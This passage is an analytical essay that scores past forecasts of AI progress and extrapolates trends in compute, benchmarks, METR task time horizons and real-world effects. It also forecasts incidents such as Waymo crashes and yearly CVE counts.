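The AI Digest survey included questions about events as well as quantities. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in each of four areas during 2025. The median answers were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what answering 50 percent to each question would have scored, although the respondents were close on most of the benchmarks. The fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

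Three questions are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the answers depended on one company's decisions about its own labels. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help a beginner with biology. Many focused on whether AI could invent a new kind of weapon, which was only one of two ways to reach the higher rating.

#### A Millennium Prize Problem

In August and September 2025, the expert panel forecast how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The median forecast was 60 percent by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), and 20 percent by 2030, according to Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about a year later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed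 in November 2026.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This clearly counts as substantial assistance under the panel's wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is much stricter, requiring that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035, and the Riemann proof doesn't show that they were wrong.

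According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the proof historic but is withholding the prize money until mathematicians understand the argument. A forecaster who expected a computer-checked proof in 2026 and one who expected no prize that year could therefore both be right.

#### Researchers' dates

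AI Impacts has collected researchers' forecasts since 2016, when it helped ask 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. The median forecast for writing a good high-school history essay was 2026, and GPT-4 could do that in 2023. The median forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

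They were too optimistic about robots. Their median forecast for when a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant was 2022. One of the fastest laundry robots that year, built at Berkeley, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour.

Most of the tasks are harder to score. Researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2049 and to do a surgeon's work by 2053, and those dates are far off. The 2016 median for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was about 2060, but the AI also had to think of the theorems itself and do this routinely. A shorter-term forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, was also hard to score. In January 2026 she predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, she recalls that she decided that summer the prediction had clearly failed,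 but found the result more ambiguous when she looked closer. Her forecast for METR's measure of task length had seemed too conservative by early March. The AI Digest's survey for 2026 can't be scored until the year is over.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, but put the even-chance date for machines being able to do every *job* at 2116. Anything that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on how researchers interpret the question, and that neither date is a reliable estimate.

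| Event | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters: 2035 | 2025 | 10 years too late |
| Olympiad gold | Domain experts: 2030 | 2025 | 5 years too late |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano: 8% | Yes | Brier score 0.85 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky: at least 16% | Yes | Brier score 0.71 or lower |
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Expert panel: 20% | Yes, in 2026 | Brier score 0.64 |
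| OpenAI raises its weapons rating in 2025 | AI Digest survey: 30% | Yes | Brier score 0.49 |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity rating in 2025 | AI Digest survey: 60% | Yes | Brier score 0.16 |
| OpenAI raises its autonomy rating in 2025 | AI Digest survey: 65% | Yes | Brier score 0.12 |
| Good high-school essay | Researchers: 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | Researchers: about 2050 | 2025 | About 25 years too late |
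| Folding laundry like a shop assistant | Researchers: 2022 | Not by then | Too early |

This table makes the forecasters look worse than they were. Nearly every event in it happened, because people write about surprises, so anyone who leaned towards "no" scores badly. About 70 percent of yes/no questions on Metaculus end in "no". The Persuasion Tournament also included many unlikely events that didn't occur, and its participants scored well on those.

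### Whether extending the trend would have done better

Only the Persuasion Tournament has a published comparison with simple forecasting rules. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' forecasts with one rule that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Tetlock's experts had lost to similar rules decades earlier.

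The institute points out that many of the questions were easy for the formulas because they were about rare events or things that change slowly. Its summary doesn't give a separate result for the AI questions, where the forecasters made their most notable mistakes.

Steinhardt recorded no baseline for MATH. Hypermind's forecasts were much too low, but extending a trend could have given even lower ones. Dan Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others introduced the benchmark in a 2021 paper, which compared models of different sizes and found that accuracy improved very slowly with scale. Extending that trend, they calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40 percent. GPT-3, one of the largest models at the time, had 175 billion, or fewer than 10¹². The next year, Google's Minerva scored above 50 percent with 540 billion parameters, after extra training on mathematical text and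 with prompts that made it work step by step.

Extending the trend would have predicted spending on the largest training runs better than the participants in the Persuasion Tournament did. The cost of these runs had been rising quickly for years, and the participants expected the increase to nearly stop.

Nobody recorded a baseline for the 2025 survey either, but its starting values allow a rough check. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change from the scores available just after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 would have missed by an average of 30 points, so the respondents clearly knew something about where AI was going. On public worry about technology, they were off by a factor of three, while a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

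Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, in line with recent growth. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Tripling the true figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold. Cybench is the clearest example of judgment making a forecast worse. Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found that some had not extended the benchmark's existing trend because they thought the tasks were hard. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

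The expert panel may have forecast METR's measure by extrapolating its past trend. METR had estimated in 2025 that task length was doubling about every seven months. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, that rate gives 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the same as the experts' median. If the experts did use this rate, they were relying on the longest record available, even though more recent models had been improving faster.

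None of the organisers recorded a baseline for the Olympiad, the Millennium Prize Problems or the researchers' milestones, and it isn't obvious what one would have been. A forecaster in 2022 could extrapolate scores on a benchmark, but then had to guess which score corresponded to Olympiad gold.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have started to compete in these tournaments, and their results also differ by type of question. Half of the questions in ForecastBench are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and interest rates. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many are about one-off events. In October 2025 the best model's overall Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. In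 July a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

ForecastBench's market questions may not test judgment as well as they appear to, because forecasters can see the market's probability from ten days before the deadline. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that simply submitting that probability would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without seeing the market's probability, barely better than answering 50 percent to everything, and 68.1 with it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market's probability, and none scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a significant improvement,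 with 76.6 and 75.6.

The superforecasters had also seen the price, so the comparison between them and the AI systems is fair in that respect. But the scores are weak evidence of how well AI can judge an event that no crowd has priced.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, had reached a similar result with a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The average of its forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market alone, so the system added some information. Most of this testing used questions whose answers were already known. Metaculus, in its summary *AI forecasting in 2026*, distrusts such tests because an AI system searching old news can come across the answer.

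Metaculus avoids that problem by asking only about the future. It compares the forecasts of a team of the best AI systems with those of a team of ten professional forecasters, whose answers the AI systems can't see. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. The AI team averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning it typically put 18 percent less probability on what happened. *FutureEval spring results* reports an average of −1.25 for early 2026, or about 1 percent less, a gap that chance could easily explain.

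| Type of question | AI team's score, second quarter of 2025 | AI team's score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The AI team was ahead only on numeric questions, which fits the order in which AI systems caught up on ForecastBench. But the spring tournament had just 99 shared questions, 27 of them numeric and nine multiple-choice, and numeric questions had been one of the AI team's weaknesses a year earlier. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the average scores were close because the AI team tended to win by larger margins.

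Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. Before the spring results, Metaculus extrapolated the scores of AI models working from a single prompt and estimated that they would pass the professionals in about June 2027. The professionals can also use AI, so the level the models have to reach may keep rising.

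## Extrapolations of measured AI trends

Metaculus estimated when AI models would pass the professionals by extending a series of past scores. Researchers keep many data series on AI, which measure different things. Training compute is an input, which depends on how much companies spend and how many chips they can get. A benchmark score measures ability on a fixed set of tasks. The time a programmer saves is a real-world effect. A forecaster can predict spending correctly but still misjudge the abilities or effects that result from it.

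### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The largest run on its list was for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017. At that rate, the largest run of May 2020 would have used about 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, one of the largest models of its time, which OpenAI presented that month, used about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

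In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom later founded Epoch AI, found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, a slower rate than the 2018 trend. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Extending the six-month rate from there gives 1.3 × 10²⁶ for February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is three to four times higher. The extrapolation was therefore too low by less than two doublings over almost three years, a much smaller error than that of the 2018 trend.

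Budgets were always going to limit the faster trend. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing power per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or grew 32 percent a year. Epoch AI later estimated about 30 percent a year for AI chips, so that trend seems to have held, although the two estimates share some data. If training runs don't get longer, any faster growth in compute has to come from buying more hardware. For compute to double every 3.4 months, hardware spending would have to grow almost ninefold every year. Doubling every six months requires spending to grow about threefold a year, which investors have so far been willing to fund.

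*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts compute trends among the few inputs predictive enough to guide near-term decisions. That is reasonable for forecasts a year or two ahead, because companies order chips and build data centres well before they use them. Extending the trend further means predicting what investors will do.

Outsiders are also losing the ability to check these forecasts. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample from 2026.

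### The price of a given ability

Another series tracks the lowest price of a fixed level of performance. Sam Altman wrote in February 2025 that this price falls about tenfold every year. *The Price of Progress*, published late that year by Gundlach and three colleagues, put the decline at five- to tenfold a year for leading models, so Altman's figure is slightly high but reasonable.

The rate depends heavily on the task, however. Epoch AI compared several benchmarks in March 2025 and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Over two years, the slowest rate would cut the price of a given ability by a factor of 81, and the fastest by a factor of 810,000. A forecaster can safely predict that the price of today's abilities will fall, but needs the history of the particular task to predict how far.

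Prices also reflect competition and cheaper hardware. After trying to remove both effects, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about three each year.

### Scaling laws

Compute interests forecasters partly because it has a steady relationship with what models can do. The best-established relationship is between compute and a model's loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

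Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of training compute *C*:

Loss = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. With that exponent, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The formula has the same form as Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative production.

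OpenAI used a version of this to make one of the most successful forecasts in AI. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers trained small models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

Loss = aC^(−b) + c

where *c* is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. GPT-4's final loss landed almost exactly on the curve.

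The report has less evidence on particular skills. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a programming test. The predictions were close for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The trend did not hold for a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was a good one given the odds, when the result went against those odds. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

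Performance is much easier to predict when averaged across many tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. His average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a group of hard tasks and 18 points for individual tasks.

### Sudden abilities

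*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists dozens of tasks that small models could not do and larger ones could, such as multi-digit arithmetic. On many of these tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose steeply. If abilities appear this way, extrapolating from the flat part of the curve will not predict the rise.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from the scoring rule. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others, its expected score is that probability raised to the tenth power.

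| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent |

When an arithmetic test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, steady progress in getting individual digits right shows up as no progress followed by a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that more than 92 percent of the sudden abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

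I think this explains a good deal of the suddenness but doesn't solve the forecaster's problem.

An answer with eight of ten digits correct is useless to someone who needs the right number, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. To predict it, a forecaster has to track the accuracy of each step and know how many steps the task has. Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models did no better than guessing, even with partial credit, until their loss fell below a certain value.

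### Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark score can't exceed 100 percent, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields, have moved through most of that curve in under two years. The best score in its makers' January 2025 paper was 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools such as web search.

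The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for November 2026 by drawing a straight line or a logistic curve through two of the scores that companies had reported by then. The logistic curve levels off at 100 percent.

| Scores used | Tools | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% (January 2025) and 20.3% (April 2025) | No | 98% | Over 99% |
| 8.0% (January 2025) and 25.4% (July 2025) | No | 72% | 93% |
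| 26.6% (February 2025) and 44.4% (July 2025) | Yes | 101% | 91% |
| 26.6% (February 2025) and 45.8% (November 2025) | Yes | 71% | 72% |

The earliest fits were much too high, and one line passed 100 percent. Scores had jumped in early 2025 as companies released models trained to reason at length, and both curves extended that unusually fast rate. The second line came close partly by luck, since it used scores without tools to predict a score with them. The last row shows a fairer success, a one-year forecast that compares scores measured the same way and misses by 2 or 3 points. The line and the curve agree there because a logistic curve is almost straight in its middle.

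A forecaster in January 2025 couldn't have fitted a useful trend to the scores. Leading models of the time scored close to zero by design, because the benchmark's makers had thrown out questions those models answered correctly. The makers wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50 percent by the end of 2025, and the best scores with tools reached about that level. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that benchmark scores are especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of the curve.

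The highest achievable score is also uncertain. Reviewers at the research group FutureHouse found that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. A perfect model might therefore score well below 100 percent, and a logistic curve with the wrong ceiling becomes inaccurate as progress slows.

High scores can also come from contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, had lost its value partly for this reason and partly because many of its tests rejected correct solutions. Models often get close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Researchers then write harder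 benchmarks, where scores start low because the questions were chosen from those that models failed. Someone who follows only the newest benchmark will therefore keep seeing low scores even as models improve.

### Combining benchmarks into one index

Ho and colleagues tried to get around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, then chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores:

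Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit better scores 73 percent, and a model two units better scores 88 percent. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

The method makes no assumption about how ability changes over time, yet the best models' ability rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A hindcast from September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's ability because reasoning models then arrived. Ho and colleagues also extended the line from October 2025 and projected about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

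A year later, that forecast looks too low, at least for one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an index of this kind. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user found that the published points also fit a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. The difference matters to forecasters because a jump may not happen again.

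Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and scoring it on later data. On three of four measures, including Epoch's own capability index and METR's task time horizon, the best fit was a pair of straight lines rather than a single one, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves did almost as well, and they give very different forecasts beyond the data. These three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models on the results. A single straight line fit best on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

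The index also gives a rough idea of how strongly ability depends on inputs. Ho and colleagues estimated that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the total yearly gain. Their range was 0.1 to 0.5, so progress might slow only slightly or fall by four fifths. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the main algorithmic gains depend on scale, the slowdown would be towards the larger end of that range.

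### METR's task time horizon

METR's measure has a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The task time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of about that length. It always solved a third of them, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

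The doubling time has shortened. The earlier figures in the table come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), and the last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | About 7 months |
| 2024 | About 6 months |
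| January to August 2025 | About 4.5 months |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months |

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. METR reported that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, but that the most recent data suggested a doubling time of about four months. Extrapolating over the 21 months from that model's release in February 2025 to November 2026 gives a horizon of 8 hours at the long-run rate and about 37 hours at the recent rate. According to Faisal, the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, so the forecast from the recent rate was about right and the one from the long-run rate was too low by a factor of five. A longer record doesn't help after a structural break, though the longest available record was the better basis for cost forecasts.

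Forecasts of even faster progress haven't always been right. Greenblatt had thought the horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but it was a little over 2. In January 2026, when the record was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and put 60 percent of her probability between 15 and 40. Seven weeks later, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If a working week is 40 hours, her first median was about 0.7 doublings too low and her revision, with a month left in the year, is about 1.3 doublings too high.

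#### The ceiling of the task set

METR changed its tasks between these forecasts and the latest results because the old ones had become too easy for the models. The time horizon of the model that prompted Cotra's revision had a 95 percent range of 5 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the tasks took people more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons, and the fix cut some of them by up to 20 percent. In May it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability.

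In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's results on a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set contains much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times are now estimates, since paying people to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

Changing the tasks can change the trend. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both an earlier version of its task suite and the replacement. If one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old tasks, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new ones. At that ratio, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would become 5.8 months on the new ones, even though the models were the same. Seven models are too few to establish this precisely, but some of the apparent speed-up may come from the new tasks.

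Doubling an AI's time horizon may take more improvement at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This doesn't explain the faster progress since early 2025, because the best models already had time horizons longer than 30 minutes by then.

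The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR hired more skilled people for its harder tasks, their times would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the measured one.

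### Whether the measurements can support a date

Costa argues that forecasters derive precise dates from measurements too weak to support them. Predicting ability from compute requires data on both for the same models, but only seven of his 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. When a benchmark changes, he calculates, researchers would need to test roughly 23 to 31 models on both versions to detect a 10 percent change in scale, but the comparisons he found had six or seven. The evidence also comes from few sources, with METR producing 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record.

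That last figure somewhat overstates the problem. METR's 52 results appear to be two readings for each of 26 systems, one at 50 percent success and one at 80. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58 percent. Costa also describes his sample as an audit, not a census.

Linking benchmarks onto one scale addresses part of his case. Ho and colleagues' index combines 38 benchmarks, measures ability without compute figures, and doesn't depend on any single test remaining usable. It also agrees fairly well with METR's measure. On the index, progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, while the fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to four is a factor of 1.75. A model's index score accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its METR time horizon (R² = 0.85).

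But any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated, even if they measure different things. The index also reduces each model to one number, and Anthropic's models did better on programming and worse on a test involving images than would be expected from that number. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting a speed-up gave false alarms in 38 percent of simulations that had no speed-up.

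Costa's objections apply most to forecasts that derive ability from compute and to those with narrow ranges. They apply less to simple extrapolation over time, which he accepts can be useful without compute data. Some of these extrapolations have also been fairly accurate. Those from September 2024 missed only slightly, and those for Humanity's Last Exam came close a year ahead. A forecaster should still widen the range to allow for changes in the test, which the usual statistical error bars don't account for.

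### From test scores to real work

An accurate forecast of benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how well models do other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index.

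Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, he puts the real horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while extrapolations of METR's measure for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied.

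The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models, so he converted their index scores into horizons, which adds error. Employees may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection he discusses. The slower growth matters more to forecasters, because a widening gap means the benchmark trend has the wrong slope for real work, whereas a constant gap would only delay real-world results by a fixed number of doublings.

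METR has found a similar weakness in tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated borderline on a task where every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a growth rate.

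Direct measurements of real-world effect are newer still. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Claude model and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a first data point, from one task with an easily measured result, so forecasters cannot yet extrapolate a trend from it.

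## Forecasts of incidents and harms

Some kinds of accidents and attacks have long enough records to forecast. A car insurer doesn't know which customers will crash next year, but it can set prices because it knows roughly how many will. If it covers 100,000 drivers, each with a 5 percent chance of making a claim, it should expect 5,000 claims, with a standard deviation of about 69, or 1.4 percent of the expected total.

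This works if the rate is stable and there are many, mostly independent cases. If a hailstorm damages 3,000 of the insurer's cars in one afternoon, those claims are not independent, and no amount of data on ordinary claims would let the insurer predict when the storm will come.

### Waymo's crashes and its freeway bans

Waymo's record looks suitable for this kind of forecast. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's calculation that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for the human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or one Waymo injury crash every 1.5 million miles.

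If nothing changed, a forecaster could expect about 185 more over the next 271 million miles. Chance would typically move that count by about 14, and the past rate is uncertain by a similar amount, so the forecast has a standard deviation of about 19, or 10 percent. The same mileage provides much less evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would still have a 4 percent chance of causing none.

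The rate may not be stable either. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the record partly describes cars that now behave differently. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The human rate is close to the 3.8 that Waymo's figures imply, but the Waymo rate is nearly twice the company's 0.7. The cars may have improved, or the researchers may have counted crashes differently. A forecaster would need to know which explanation is right before extending either rate.

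None of these rates would have helped anyone foresee Waymo's freeway incidents in California or the suspension of service that followed. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they add nothing to its injury-crash count. A business that relied on freeway rides would still have lost them in every city at once, even though a company insuring Waymo against injury claims would have lost nothing.

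Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but the cars in a fleet share software. If one car misreads a road closure, the next to arrive may well misread it too.

Incidents similar to those in November had led Waymo to pause its freeway service in May, and it only began restoring rides in late July. A forecaster in August could reasonably have expected another car to drive into a construction zone. To predict the ban, she would also have had to guess how regulators would respond to a second round of incidents.

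### Software vulnerabilities

Security researchers list publicly reported software flaws in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2026), a non-profit group, forecast a median of 59,427 new entries for the year, with a 90 percent interval of 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026).

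The security company VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 CVEs by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, more than twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts were within FIRST's forecast interval, but VulnCheck's was 69 percent above the median forecast with seven weeks of the year left.

The final count could still fall outside the interval. VulnCheck's total had grown by an average of 316 a day, and it would have to grow by about 364 a day from then on to pass the upper bound. In August, the busiest month up to that point, it grew by 346 a day, based on Google figures reported by Greig (2026). At that pace, the year's total would be about 116,900, less than 1 percent below the bound.

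FIRST's upper bound is 1.98 times its median, and its median is 1.98 times its lower bound. This suggests a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If so, the forecast implied about a 10 percent chance of more than 100,000 flaws and a 5 percent chance of more than 118,000. (Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, put the chance of exceeding 118,000 at 10 percent in Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). That would use up all of the 10 percent that a 90 percent interval leaves outside it, and leave no chance of a count below 30,012.)

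The median was a poor guide, and the range was much better. A security team that hired enough people for 59,000 flaws would have been overwhelmed, while one with a plan for the upper end of the range could have coped. But the range was very wide, and its lower part was hardly worth planning for. A count of 30,012 would have been a 40 percent drop from 2025, after years of increases. The probability distribution implied by the forecast gives about a one in three chance of any drop at all, which seems far too high.

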